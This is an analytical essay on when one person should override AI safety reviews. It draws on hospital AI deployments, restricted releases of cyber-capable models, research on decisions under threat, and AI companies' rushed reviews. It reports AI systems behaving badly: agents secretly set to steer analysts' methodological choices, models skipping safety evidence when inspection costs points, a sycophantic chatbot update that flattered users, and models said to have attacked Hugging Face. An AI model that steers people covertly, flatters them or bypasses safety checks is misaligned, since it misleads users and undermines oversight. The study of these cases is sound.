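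Suppose the full review in the earlier example catches only 30% of defects because of problems like this. The expected loss is then 15 from overriding and 20 from waiting, so overriding appears better. But the defects that the review misses now add an expected loss of 35 instead of 20, whether the company releases the system now or later. The formula only compares releasing now with releasing later, so it leaves out the option of not releasing at all. If the available tests are weak, it may be better to design another test or not release the system.

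Nobody knows whether the early use of AI saved more lives than it lost. Mann and colleagues found no evaluation at all for 24 of the 66 tools, including six of the nine that monitored patients for deterioration. People affiliated with the developers wrote 60 of the studies that the researchers did find, and 59 of those supported the tool, compared with only 14 of 30 independent studies. The researchers found no randomised trial that measured whether any of the tools improved patients' health.

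### Switching off the sepsis alert

The University of Michigan made the opposite kind of decision in April 2020, when its hospital paused alerts from another Epic product, which warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first Covid patient had arrived between three and four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the problem at Michigan and three other hospital groups. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients three weeks after the first Covid case than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts per day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study didn't measure accuracy. The model was trained on earlier patients and may have been less accurate for Covid patients, but the people still in hospital were also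 sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

The hospital therefore stopped the alerts without proof that they were wrong. For a stop override, c is the benefit lost on each day the system is off. Here it was probably small, because staff could still look for sepsis themselves, and even accurate alerts are of little use if nobody has time to answer them. Staff could also turn the alerts back on later, while every false alarm took a nurse away from somebody else during the busiest weeks of the year.

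Later evidence suggests that Michigan gave up little by pausing the sepsis model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside test at a large academic centre, where the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis yet raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. It ranked patients correctly only 63% of the time. The hospital didn't have these results in April 2020, but the pause was justified without them because the hospital could restart the model at any time.

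### What careful preparation added

The Deterioration Index did better once hospitals had prepared for it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied four general wards where nurses and doctors followed an agreed routine after each alert. The study compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, two groups that should be alike in most other ways. The alerts were associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in emergencies such as cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care, although the true effect could be from 1 to 20 points.

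A much larger study of the same index appeared in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, where deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of death fell by 18%, or about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. If the index and the new routine caused the whole improvement, a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year would have roughly one more death for every eleven days it delayed introducing them.

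Delaying a benefit of that size does substantial harm, but an overstretched ward that merely switched the index on during the first wave, in April 2020, would probably have gained less. The New Jersey group spent several years refining the alerts at one hospital, training staff and sending each alert straight to a rapid response team. One of the senior researchers credits the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm". The study also compares patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain some of the fall.

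Preparation can therefore increase a system's benefit as well as reveal its defects. The sepsis tool TREWS is another example. Its developers at Johns Hopkins worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a multi-site trial in which sepsis deaths fell. By contrast, staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. If a hospital leaves nurses out of the review to save two weeks, it may release a system that nobody uses.

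### Hospital oversight by 2026

In 2020, during the pandemic, the FDA let makers extend some tools to new uses without a review, including one that checks the position of a breathing tube on X-ray. According to FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*, a group of these temporary policies is no longer in effect, but the emergency authorisations for individual devices continued after the public health emergency ended.

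Ordinary review has changed less. Most AI devices reach American hospitals by a route that requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't require its maker to show that patients do better. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to the article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. In the formula, s may be low for the defects that matter most to patients, because this review doesn't check for them directly.

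Wong and colleagues argue that any health system using AI alerts must be able to assess and disable them rapidly. A hospital that can do this is better able to reverse a deployment that goes wrong, so it has a stronger case for adopting a promising tool early.

### Giving defenders the model first

The problem was sharper in cyber defence in 2026, because holding a model back for further review also kept it from defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by choosing who got their models first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared how others would use the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. Early access allowed Mozilla to fix bugs in Firefox before the public release.

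OpenAI offered access to a much larger group. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, opened its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams who had proved their identity. Those who went through further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and can examine finished software without its source code. OpenAI first offered this version to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict customers whose use it couldn't see, such as those who reach the model through another company's platform. In June, the successor model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was still open only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

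OpenAI chose broad access because it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a fair objection to a handpicked list, which would probably include a large software company but leave out a rural hospital with one IT technician, even though the hospital may need the help more.

A longer list is also harder to police. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model or letting someone steal their access. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one user does so is 0.5% with 50 users and 39% with 5,000. One rogue user whom the company can cut off does less harm than a public release, but vetting has to improve as the list grows, or early access will no longer be meaningfully limited.

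Limited release is a third option in the invented example, beside waiting and overriding. Suppose the company gives the system to selected defenders on the first day while the ten-day review continues. If those defenders can prevent 70% of the daily harm, the harm remaining over the ten days is 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 6. If their access creates 5% of the risk of a full release, that adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The total is 7.5, about half the total for the two-day review, assuming no rollback. If the defenders can prevent only 20% of the harm, the total rises to 17.5 and the two-day review is better. Choosing the right defenders therefore matters as much as limiting the release.

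The daily loss from delay should also include only what the new system would add to tools that have already passed a review. A defender who can find a flaw with an existing model loses little by waiting for a new one. By OpenAI's own count, its existing security product had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April 2026.

Before a limited release, a company has to be able to run the model safely itself, as became clear with OpenAI's Astra model in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold and that OpenAI could not rule this out. One way a model can reach that threshold is by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements,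 and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company planned more testing before any release. A model like this could do damage while its own developers are testing it, so releasing it only to trusted defenders doesn't avoid the danger.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI described the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These burdens fall mostly on OpenAI. The company argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers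 do, but it didn't estimate how much the delay set defenders back. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell whether two weeks was too long or too short.

Even a rough figure would help an official considering overriding a review. In the hospital attack, the head of security would have to show that the harm elsewhere is growing too fast to wait even two days for a review to justify going beyond a limited release to ten hospitals.

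## How well one person decides under time pressure

To override a safety review during the hospital attack, the head of security must judge within an hour or two how fast the harm is growing and how likely the new system is to fail. Letting her decide alone saves the time a committee would spend arguing, but it improves the decision only if she judges well under pressure. That seems to depend on how familiar the problem is to her and whether people who disagree can still reach her.

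### What a threat does to an organisation

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argue in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that people, groups and organisations react to threats similarly. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes make them more likely to use the response they have practised most. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, explain that a threat in this theory is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

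A rival's launch fits this definition as well as an attack on hospitals does, because the definition depends on how the people involved see the event. Suppose a chief executive usually talks to the reviewers, the security staff and a couple of sceptical directors before a release. A rival launches on Thursday, and by Friday morning she is talking only to the head of product and a lawyer, although nobody has excluded the reviewers. The company then does what it has practised most and launches. If Staw and colleagues are right, a crisis gives one person more power while less information reaches that person.

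Falling back on habit can be useful. A fire crew that follows its drill at an ordinary house fire is usually doing the right thing. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues thought it could be useful, although later writers mostly treat it as harmful. The research review *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* attributes the danger to threats that are large, unforeseen and new. An emergency involving a new AI system could easily be all three.

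The evidence is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier studies, including mid-century experiments on stress, and collected no new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the four decades of work that followed and finds that researchers often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. It calls for studies to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity. The theory is a good reason to check who has stopped talking to the chief executive, but it can't predict how much worse her decisions will be.

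### Whether crises centralise decisions

In *Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited* (1993), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin used case studies of governments in crises to argue that centralisation is only one pattern among several. Sometimes people on the spot act before anyone senior understands what is happening, and sometimes leaders avoid deciding. This challenged the belief, held by many officials, that power moves to the top in a crisis and that it should.

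Naming a single decision-maker doesn't guarantee that she will make the decision. During the hospital attack, an engineer with access to the unreviewed system might give it to a hospital where her sister works before the head of security has woken up. The head of security can also become a bottleneck. If 40 hospitals each need a separate answer that takes 15 minutes, she will need ten hours, while five regional deputies sharing the work would need two.

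In an experiment with US Navy trainees published in 1991, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested whether stress makes leaders disregard other people's views. Each trainee made a judgement, learned what a partner of higher or lower status had chosen, and then made a final decision. Trainees under stress gave their partner's view more weight, even when they had the higher status. This suggests that an executive under stress may listen to an objection if somebody can get it to her. It doesn't refute Staw and colleagues, because the task was simple and the trainees were given their partner's view.

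### When an expert's instinct deserves trust

People who defend letting one person decide often point to that person's experience. A chief executive who has launched thirty products may feel that the reviewers are worrying too much, and may be right without being able to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders often decide this way, recognising a type of fire and doing what worked before without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, however, spent much of his career documenting confident experts whose predictions were barely better than chance.

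Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their disagreement about expert intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues the expert notices predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds.

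Burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways, and a fire commander who guesses badly usually finds out within minutes. The release of a new AI model offers little of that regularity or quick feedback. Each model differs from the last, often in ways its developers discover only later, so a pattern of test results that was harmless in one may be a warning in the next. Feedback on the gravest risks is slow, ambiguous or absent. If nobody has made a toxin with the model after a year, that may be because the safeguards worked or because nobody tried.

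The lack of feedback also makes people who take risks seem better at judging them than they are. If each of 20 hurried releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. An executive who approved all 20 will probably have seen no disasters, and may well conclude that she has excellent judgement.

Some other people in the company have more reason to trust their intuition than the chief executive does. A tester who spends every day trying to get past the refusals of AI models learns within seconds whether a trick has worked, so her feeling that the safeguards are weak deserves some trust, but her guess about how many users would misuse the model deserves much less. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some parts of a job but not in others. An engineer who has watched a running system every day for a year, with its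 ordinary faults and false alarms, also has more reason to trust her instinct about stopping it than the chief executive has to trust an instinct about releasing a new one.

### Individuals and groups in experiments

In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the common belief that groups decide more slowly than individuals. In one experiment, Princeton students drew coloured balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of each colour. The mix later changed without notice, and the students had to say which way, losing points if they waited too long. In another, they set interest rates in a simulated economy. They did both tasks alone and in groups of five.

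The groups made better decisions on average and didn't wait for significantly more evidence before making them. Groups that used majority rule and groups that required unanimity didn't differ significantly in how long they waited. In a 2008 follow-up with Berkeley students, groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one.

However, Blinder and Morgan measured time in draws or simulated months, not minutes. Five people may need no more evidence than one person and still take longer to agree on what it means. The students were also already in the same room with nothing else to do, while a company may need an hour to find its reviewers on a Saturday night.

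Time pressure makes individuals worse at some tasks. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter (2006) had people play a game in which they tried to guess a number close to a fraction of everyone's average guess. Players earned less under high time pressure than under low. But when the payoff shrank with each second they took, people under high pressure decided faster and no worse, so some of the time they took without that incentive was probably wasted.

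None of these experiments involved a decision that could kill anyone, but they still give fair reason to doubt that one person necessarily decides faster than a group. A company with reviewers on call can probably get a group decision with only a short delay, along with the protection against individual error described earlier.

### Companies in the Great Recession

Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2021) studied real organisations under pressure in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, using a survey of companies in ten rich countries and census data on American factories. Before the 2008 recession, the survey had asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters and how much say they had over hiring, new products and marketing. In the industries that the recession hit hardest, companies that had delegated more power to plant managers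 outperformed centralised ones.

The researchers think local knowledge became more valuable when conditions were changing fast. A plant manager whose biggest customer has just cancelled an order can change production that afternoon, while headquarters is still working from last quarter's figures.

The study measured growth, which is only loosely connected to safety, since a company can recover from a bad year. The companies also chose how to organise themselves, so those that delegated may have differed in other ways. Delegation in these factories gave each manager power only over her own plant, whereas letting every senior engineer release a model would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

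The point about knowledge carries over to the hospital attack. The technicians in each hospital know which machines they can disconnect and which are keeping patients alive, so the company should leave that choice to them.

### Authority for whoever knows most

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, high-reliability organisations that had far fewer serious accidents than one might expect from such dangerous work. They found that rank mattered most in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, even a junior person, and went back up the hierarchy afterwards. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

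One of their best-known examples is a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, his superiors commended him in a formal ceremony. Everybody on board saw that he was rewarded for admitting a mistake, even though it had disrupted the whole ship.

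This is a serious challenge to the case for the chief executive, because it keeps most of what Hamilton wanted. One person still decides at any moment, and everybody knows who it is. But the decision doesn't have to wait while information travels up four levels and an order travels back down, losing detail at each step. On this view, the decision should go to whoever understands the system best at the time, who will hardly ever be the chief executive. For the biology model, it might be the tester who found the prompt that defeats the refusals.

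High-reliability practices may also counter threat rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends them for emergencies, along with crew resource management, which airlines use to train junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to listen.

But a carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, which gives them the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Nobody knows a new AI model as well as a deckhand knows a flight deck, and the relevant knowledge is likely to be scattered, with the biologist understanding the model and the hospital technician understanding the network. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations for their good records, so they couldn't easily show that deference to expertise had caused those records, since unsafe organisations might defer to their experts too.

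Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. The tester can say that the safeguards will fail against a determined attacker, but knowing the model well gives her no special right to decide whether to accept that in order to protect the hospitals.

### Four decisions made in a hurry

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. By about 9:40 hijackers had flown planes into both towers of the World Trade Center and into the Pentagon. Sliney ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had ever done, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. He didn't know how many other planes had been hijacked, but the order made sense whether there were none or ten. He left controllers and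 pilots to work out where each plane could go. Some regional centres had already stopped traffic on their own authority.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. On a call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might stiffen the rubber seals in the rocket joints. The forecast was for a night below freezing. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center criticized the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break in the call. During it, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the advice, and the officials who gave the final order to launch never heard about the argument.

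In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The head of the Centers for Disease Control proposed vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford met experts on 24 March, asked whether anyone disagreed, and offered to speak in private with anybody who had doubts. Nobody took up the offer, and he announced the programme that day. More than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. The expected pandemic never came, and the vaccine was associated with about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

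At least one government adviser had wondered about making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the official post-mortem, criticised the planners for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. Production had to start in spring for the vaccine to be ready by autumn, but the decision to inject people could have waited. By autumn there was still no sign of an epidemic.

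In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the fuel in reactor 1 began to melt. On the evening of 12 March, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, began pumping in seawater, which would ruin the reactor for good. About twenty minutes later, an executive from the plant's owner, TEPCO, phoned from the prime minister's office and told him to stop because the government hadn't approved it yet. Headquarters agreed. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to ignore what he was about to say, then loudly gave the order to stop over the video link. He kept pumping, and the government gave its approval within the hour.

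| Decision | Who decided | What they knew | Dissent that reached them | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing all aircraft, 2001 | Operations manager at the command centre | Several hijackings, total unknown | None of note | Yes, at the cost of days of disruption |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA's launch officials, on managers' advice | Cold weather, but not the engineers' objection | None about the seals | No, once the boosters had lit |
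| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | President, on the advice of health officials | One outbreak, severity uncertain | None, although he asked for it | Officials could stop it, but not reverse the injuries |
| Seawater at Fukushima, 2011 | Plant manager, against orders | Reactor overheating, no other water to hand | A direct order to stop | No, but the reactor was already wrecked |

In this table, distance from the problem separates the good decisions from the bad ones better than rank does. Sliney and Yoshida worked in operations and could see the problem developing, while Ford and the launch officials depended on summaries from people who had already made up their minds. Ford's case is the more worrying of the two, because he did what a careful executive should do and still heard no objection. Experts who have just agreed in front of a president are unlikely to go to him privately soon afterward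 and object.

Fukushima also counts against centralising decisions for the sake of speed. If Yoshida had obeyed, the pumps would have stood idle while people in Tokyo discussed the matter. But in 2008, when he headed the TEPCO department that handled an estimate that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, he was among the managers who thought it unrealistic. A nuclear engineer gets plenty of practice at judging whether a reactor needs water, but almost none at judging the risk of a tsunami that comes once in a thousand years.

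The four cases are a bad sample because they are famous. Suppose executives overrule 1,000 safety warnings, of which 50 are sound and five are followed by a disaster. Historians will write about the five. Their readers will learn that executives who ignore warnings kill people, but won't hear about the 950 baseless warnings that reviewers would have enforced, doing some harm. Successful defiance also makes a good story, so Yoshida is much better known than any plant manager who disobeyed an order and made things worse.

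Outcomes can also mislead about how good a decision was. Later studies found that much of the water pumped into the Fukushima reactors in the first days leaked into other pipes, so the seawater probably helped less than people thought at the time. Yoshida's decision was still sensible given what he knew. Similarly, if the weather in Florida had been warmer, the Thiokol managers would have made the same decision and it would have been forgotten.

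### Advice from an AI agent

In 2026 a hurried executive may get the reviewers' findings from an AI agent that has read the file and drafted a recommendation. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that people still make the important go/no-go decisions at the leading AI companies, but warn that a person who formally approves a decision tends to accept what others have prepared. Part of their evidence is a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been set to favour.

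Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin ran that trial at Anthropic and published it as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for a realistic statistical analysis. They had to estimate whether an advice programme for farms had worked and recommend whether to expand it. This involved four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions also told the agent to stay honest about the data and to change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way.

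If the agents had had no influence, the analysts would have matched them about half the time. If a share f of the choices followed the coin and the rest would have been the same either way, the analysts matched the agent in f + (1 − f)/2 of cases. Setting this equal to 86% gives f = 72%, so in roughly seven choices out of ten, the analyst would have chosen the other method if the coin had landed the other way. This estimate assumes that nobody picked an option just to spite the agent.

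Forming an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from an AI agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference dropped it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, against 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited the agent. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

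The agents affected the final recommendation much less than the choices about method, with a gap of 18 points compared with 72. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the effect on the overall recommendation fell short of conventional significance in the main statistical model. The researchers explain that the analysts had calculated a result by then and were comparing it with a threshold fixed in advance, a productivity gain of 3–4%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* adds that the agent's earlier advice could have influenced the calculation itself. An executive who holds to a safety threshold may likewise be relying on a score that depends on which tests the agent preferred.

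The 86% probably overstates what happens in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' positions. Also, following a good argument for a reasonable method isn't a failure of judgement. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Agents may also prevent mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used one made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence.

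In five experiments with 3,132 people, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave participants incorrect AI suggestions on difficult questions. The participants became much less willing to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones barely helped.

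Expertise isn't a reliable defence against error. The Transmitter recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

An agent may also fail to look at the evidence. Tafveez (2026) tested this in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* with GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study used 900 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. In each one, a model could inspect the available safety evidence or deploy a system immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and a halt earned nothing. In most scenarios, the penalty for inspecting the evidence was between 0 and 60 points.

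When the evidence was a named report that the model could open, Opus inspected it in 96% of runs, Sonnet in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. In a smaller follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four models inspected the evidence every time when there was no penalty for doing so. With a 60-point penalty, the rates fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

It was reasonable to skip some of these inspections. Let p be the chance of a problem, and assume that every problem the model fails to find causes a failure. Deploying without inspecting then earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting, and halting if there is a problem, earns 100(1 − p) minus the points deducted for the inspection. Before that deduction, inspecting adds 150p points, which is 15 when p is 10% and 105 when p is 70%. An inspection that deducts 60 points is therefore worthwhile at 70% but not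 at 10%.

A model that followed this arithmetic would inspect much more often as the probability rose, but raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points in any model. The severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect. For o3, inspection rose from 15% when the problem was negligible to 89% when it was serious, although the points for failure were the same. Yet the models' explanations nearly always used expected value, so an executive who read only the explanation would think that the agent had weighed the probability.

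The models usually acted well on what they found. Opus and Sonnet halted in every case that called for it, GPT-5.5 in 94% and o3 in 88%. When asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet went back to inspecting almost every time. Tafveez suggests they may have treated inspection as part of the procedure instead of an optional expense. The test was artificial because the models knew that the evidence existed and what it would cost, while an agent in a real company may have to notice that something is missing.

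A company can reduce these risks with little effort by requiring the agent to open the full test results and by having a second agent argue for the opposite decision. It can also test the executive. Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the human approver rejects. American airport security similarly tests its X-ray operators by projecting fake images of weapons onto their screens.

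### When central decisions go well

One person tends to decide well when the problem is of a familiar kind, the information comes directly from the people handling it, and a mistake would do little harm or could be corrected. Sliney had never grounded the country's aircraft before, but he was asking pilots and controllers to do something they did every day. A chief executive who replaces a malfunctioning AI system with last month's version is in a similar position, and there is little reason to make her wait for a committee.

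Centralized decisions go badly when the decision-maker has to rely on a summary, when subordinates have already settled their disagreements, and when the step is too large to reverse. All three conditions would apply to a chief executive who published the biology model's weights on a Friday night after reading a one-page memo, and more experience launching products wouldn't help her much.

The head of security falls somewhere in between. She knows networks and has seen attacks before, so she can probably tell whether this one is real, but she has no comparable experience with the new model. She can limit the decision by starting with ten hospitals and access she can cut off, and she can call the tester who is most worried about the model instead of asking in a meeting whether anyone objects.

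Kahneman and Klein also recommend a precaution that Klein calls a premortem. Before committing to a plan, everyone involved imagines that it has failed and spends a few minutes writing down why. People who wouldn't volunteer an objection to their boss will often give honest reasons when she asks why the plan failed. With four people on a call, this takes about ten minutes, less time than TEPCO and the prime minister's office spent deciding about the seawater.

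## Emergencies and deadlines in the record of AI companies

The case for letting one person override a safety review depends partly on whether AI executives have faced emergencies or only deadlines. An executive can take ten minutes for a premortem even during an attack on hospitals, and one who is hurrying only to meet a launch date could usually take another week. In the publicly known cases, most of them at OpenAI, the people who cut reviews short seem to have been following a schedule or a business plan. Nobody has reported that any of them was trying to end harm that was already growing.

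### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major new models before either company released them. That winter OpenAI's directors were considering three contentious additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recounts that he told the directors the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

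If Hagey is right, nobody had to order an override, because the directors would have believed the review was over. Altman may have made an honest mistake, such as treating an informal agreement as an approval. In 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had misled the directors about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside investigation had found that concerns about product safety weren't the reason the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. That finding doesn't establish whether the safety board had approved the other two features.

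At about the same time, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 was involved, but later confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had approved the trials only afterwards. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

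A small trial is a cautious way to release something, and this one caused no known harm. But reviewers find it hard to reject a test that has already run without trouble, so the board's later approval is weak evidence that it would have approved the test beforehand. There was also no emergency, since people in India already had a working search engine and a delay would have hurt only Microsoft's plans.

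### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had been given about a week to check it for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and that they had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

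The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives wanted to launch the model before Google's developer conference, which started the day after the launch. Safety staff's tests suggested that the model was safe enough, but the staff were working 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. The Journal's sources said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, rated the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" range, and the company's rules at the time permitted release at that level. An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the later analysis.

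In a real fast-track review, the reviewers decide which tests they can skip. OpenAI's review was fast-track only on paper, because executives picked the release date and the testers did what they could before then. If OpenAI had waited another week, Google would have had more of the attention and users would have kept using the previous model.

Short reviews seem to have become normal after that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. This defence is reasonable for tests that a computer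 can finish overnight, but less convincing for problems that people find only after weeks of trying unusual things.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and agreed with people's doubts and anger. One user who claimed to have stopped taking medication posted ChatGPT's congratulations online.

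OpenAI published an unusually frank account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had passed its formal tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

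The account mentions no launch deadline, rival release or emergency. OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were favourable, despite a few testers' unease. Strictly speaking, nobody overrode the review, because the testers' unease didn't count as a reason to block a release. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative, so an executive who ignored the same warning today would be overriding the review more openly.

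OpenAI took a few days to reverse the update. It watched the reaction over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late Sunday night, and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The rollback was easy because the previous version was ready and had already been in use. But the update had reached users all over the world by then, and the rollback couldn't undo anything they had done on the updated model's advice.

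### The employees who asked for monitoring

In 2026, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to DT Next's reprint of the full article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

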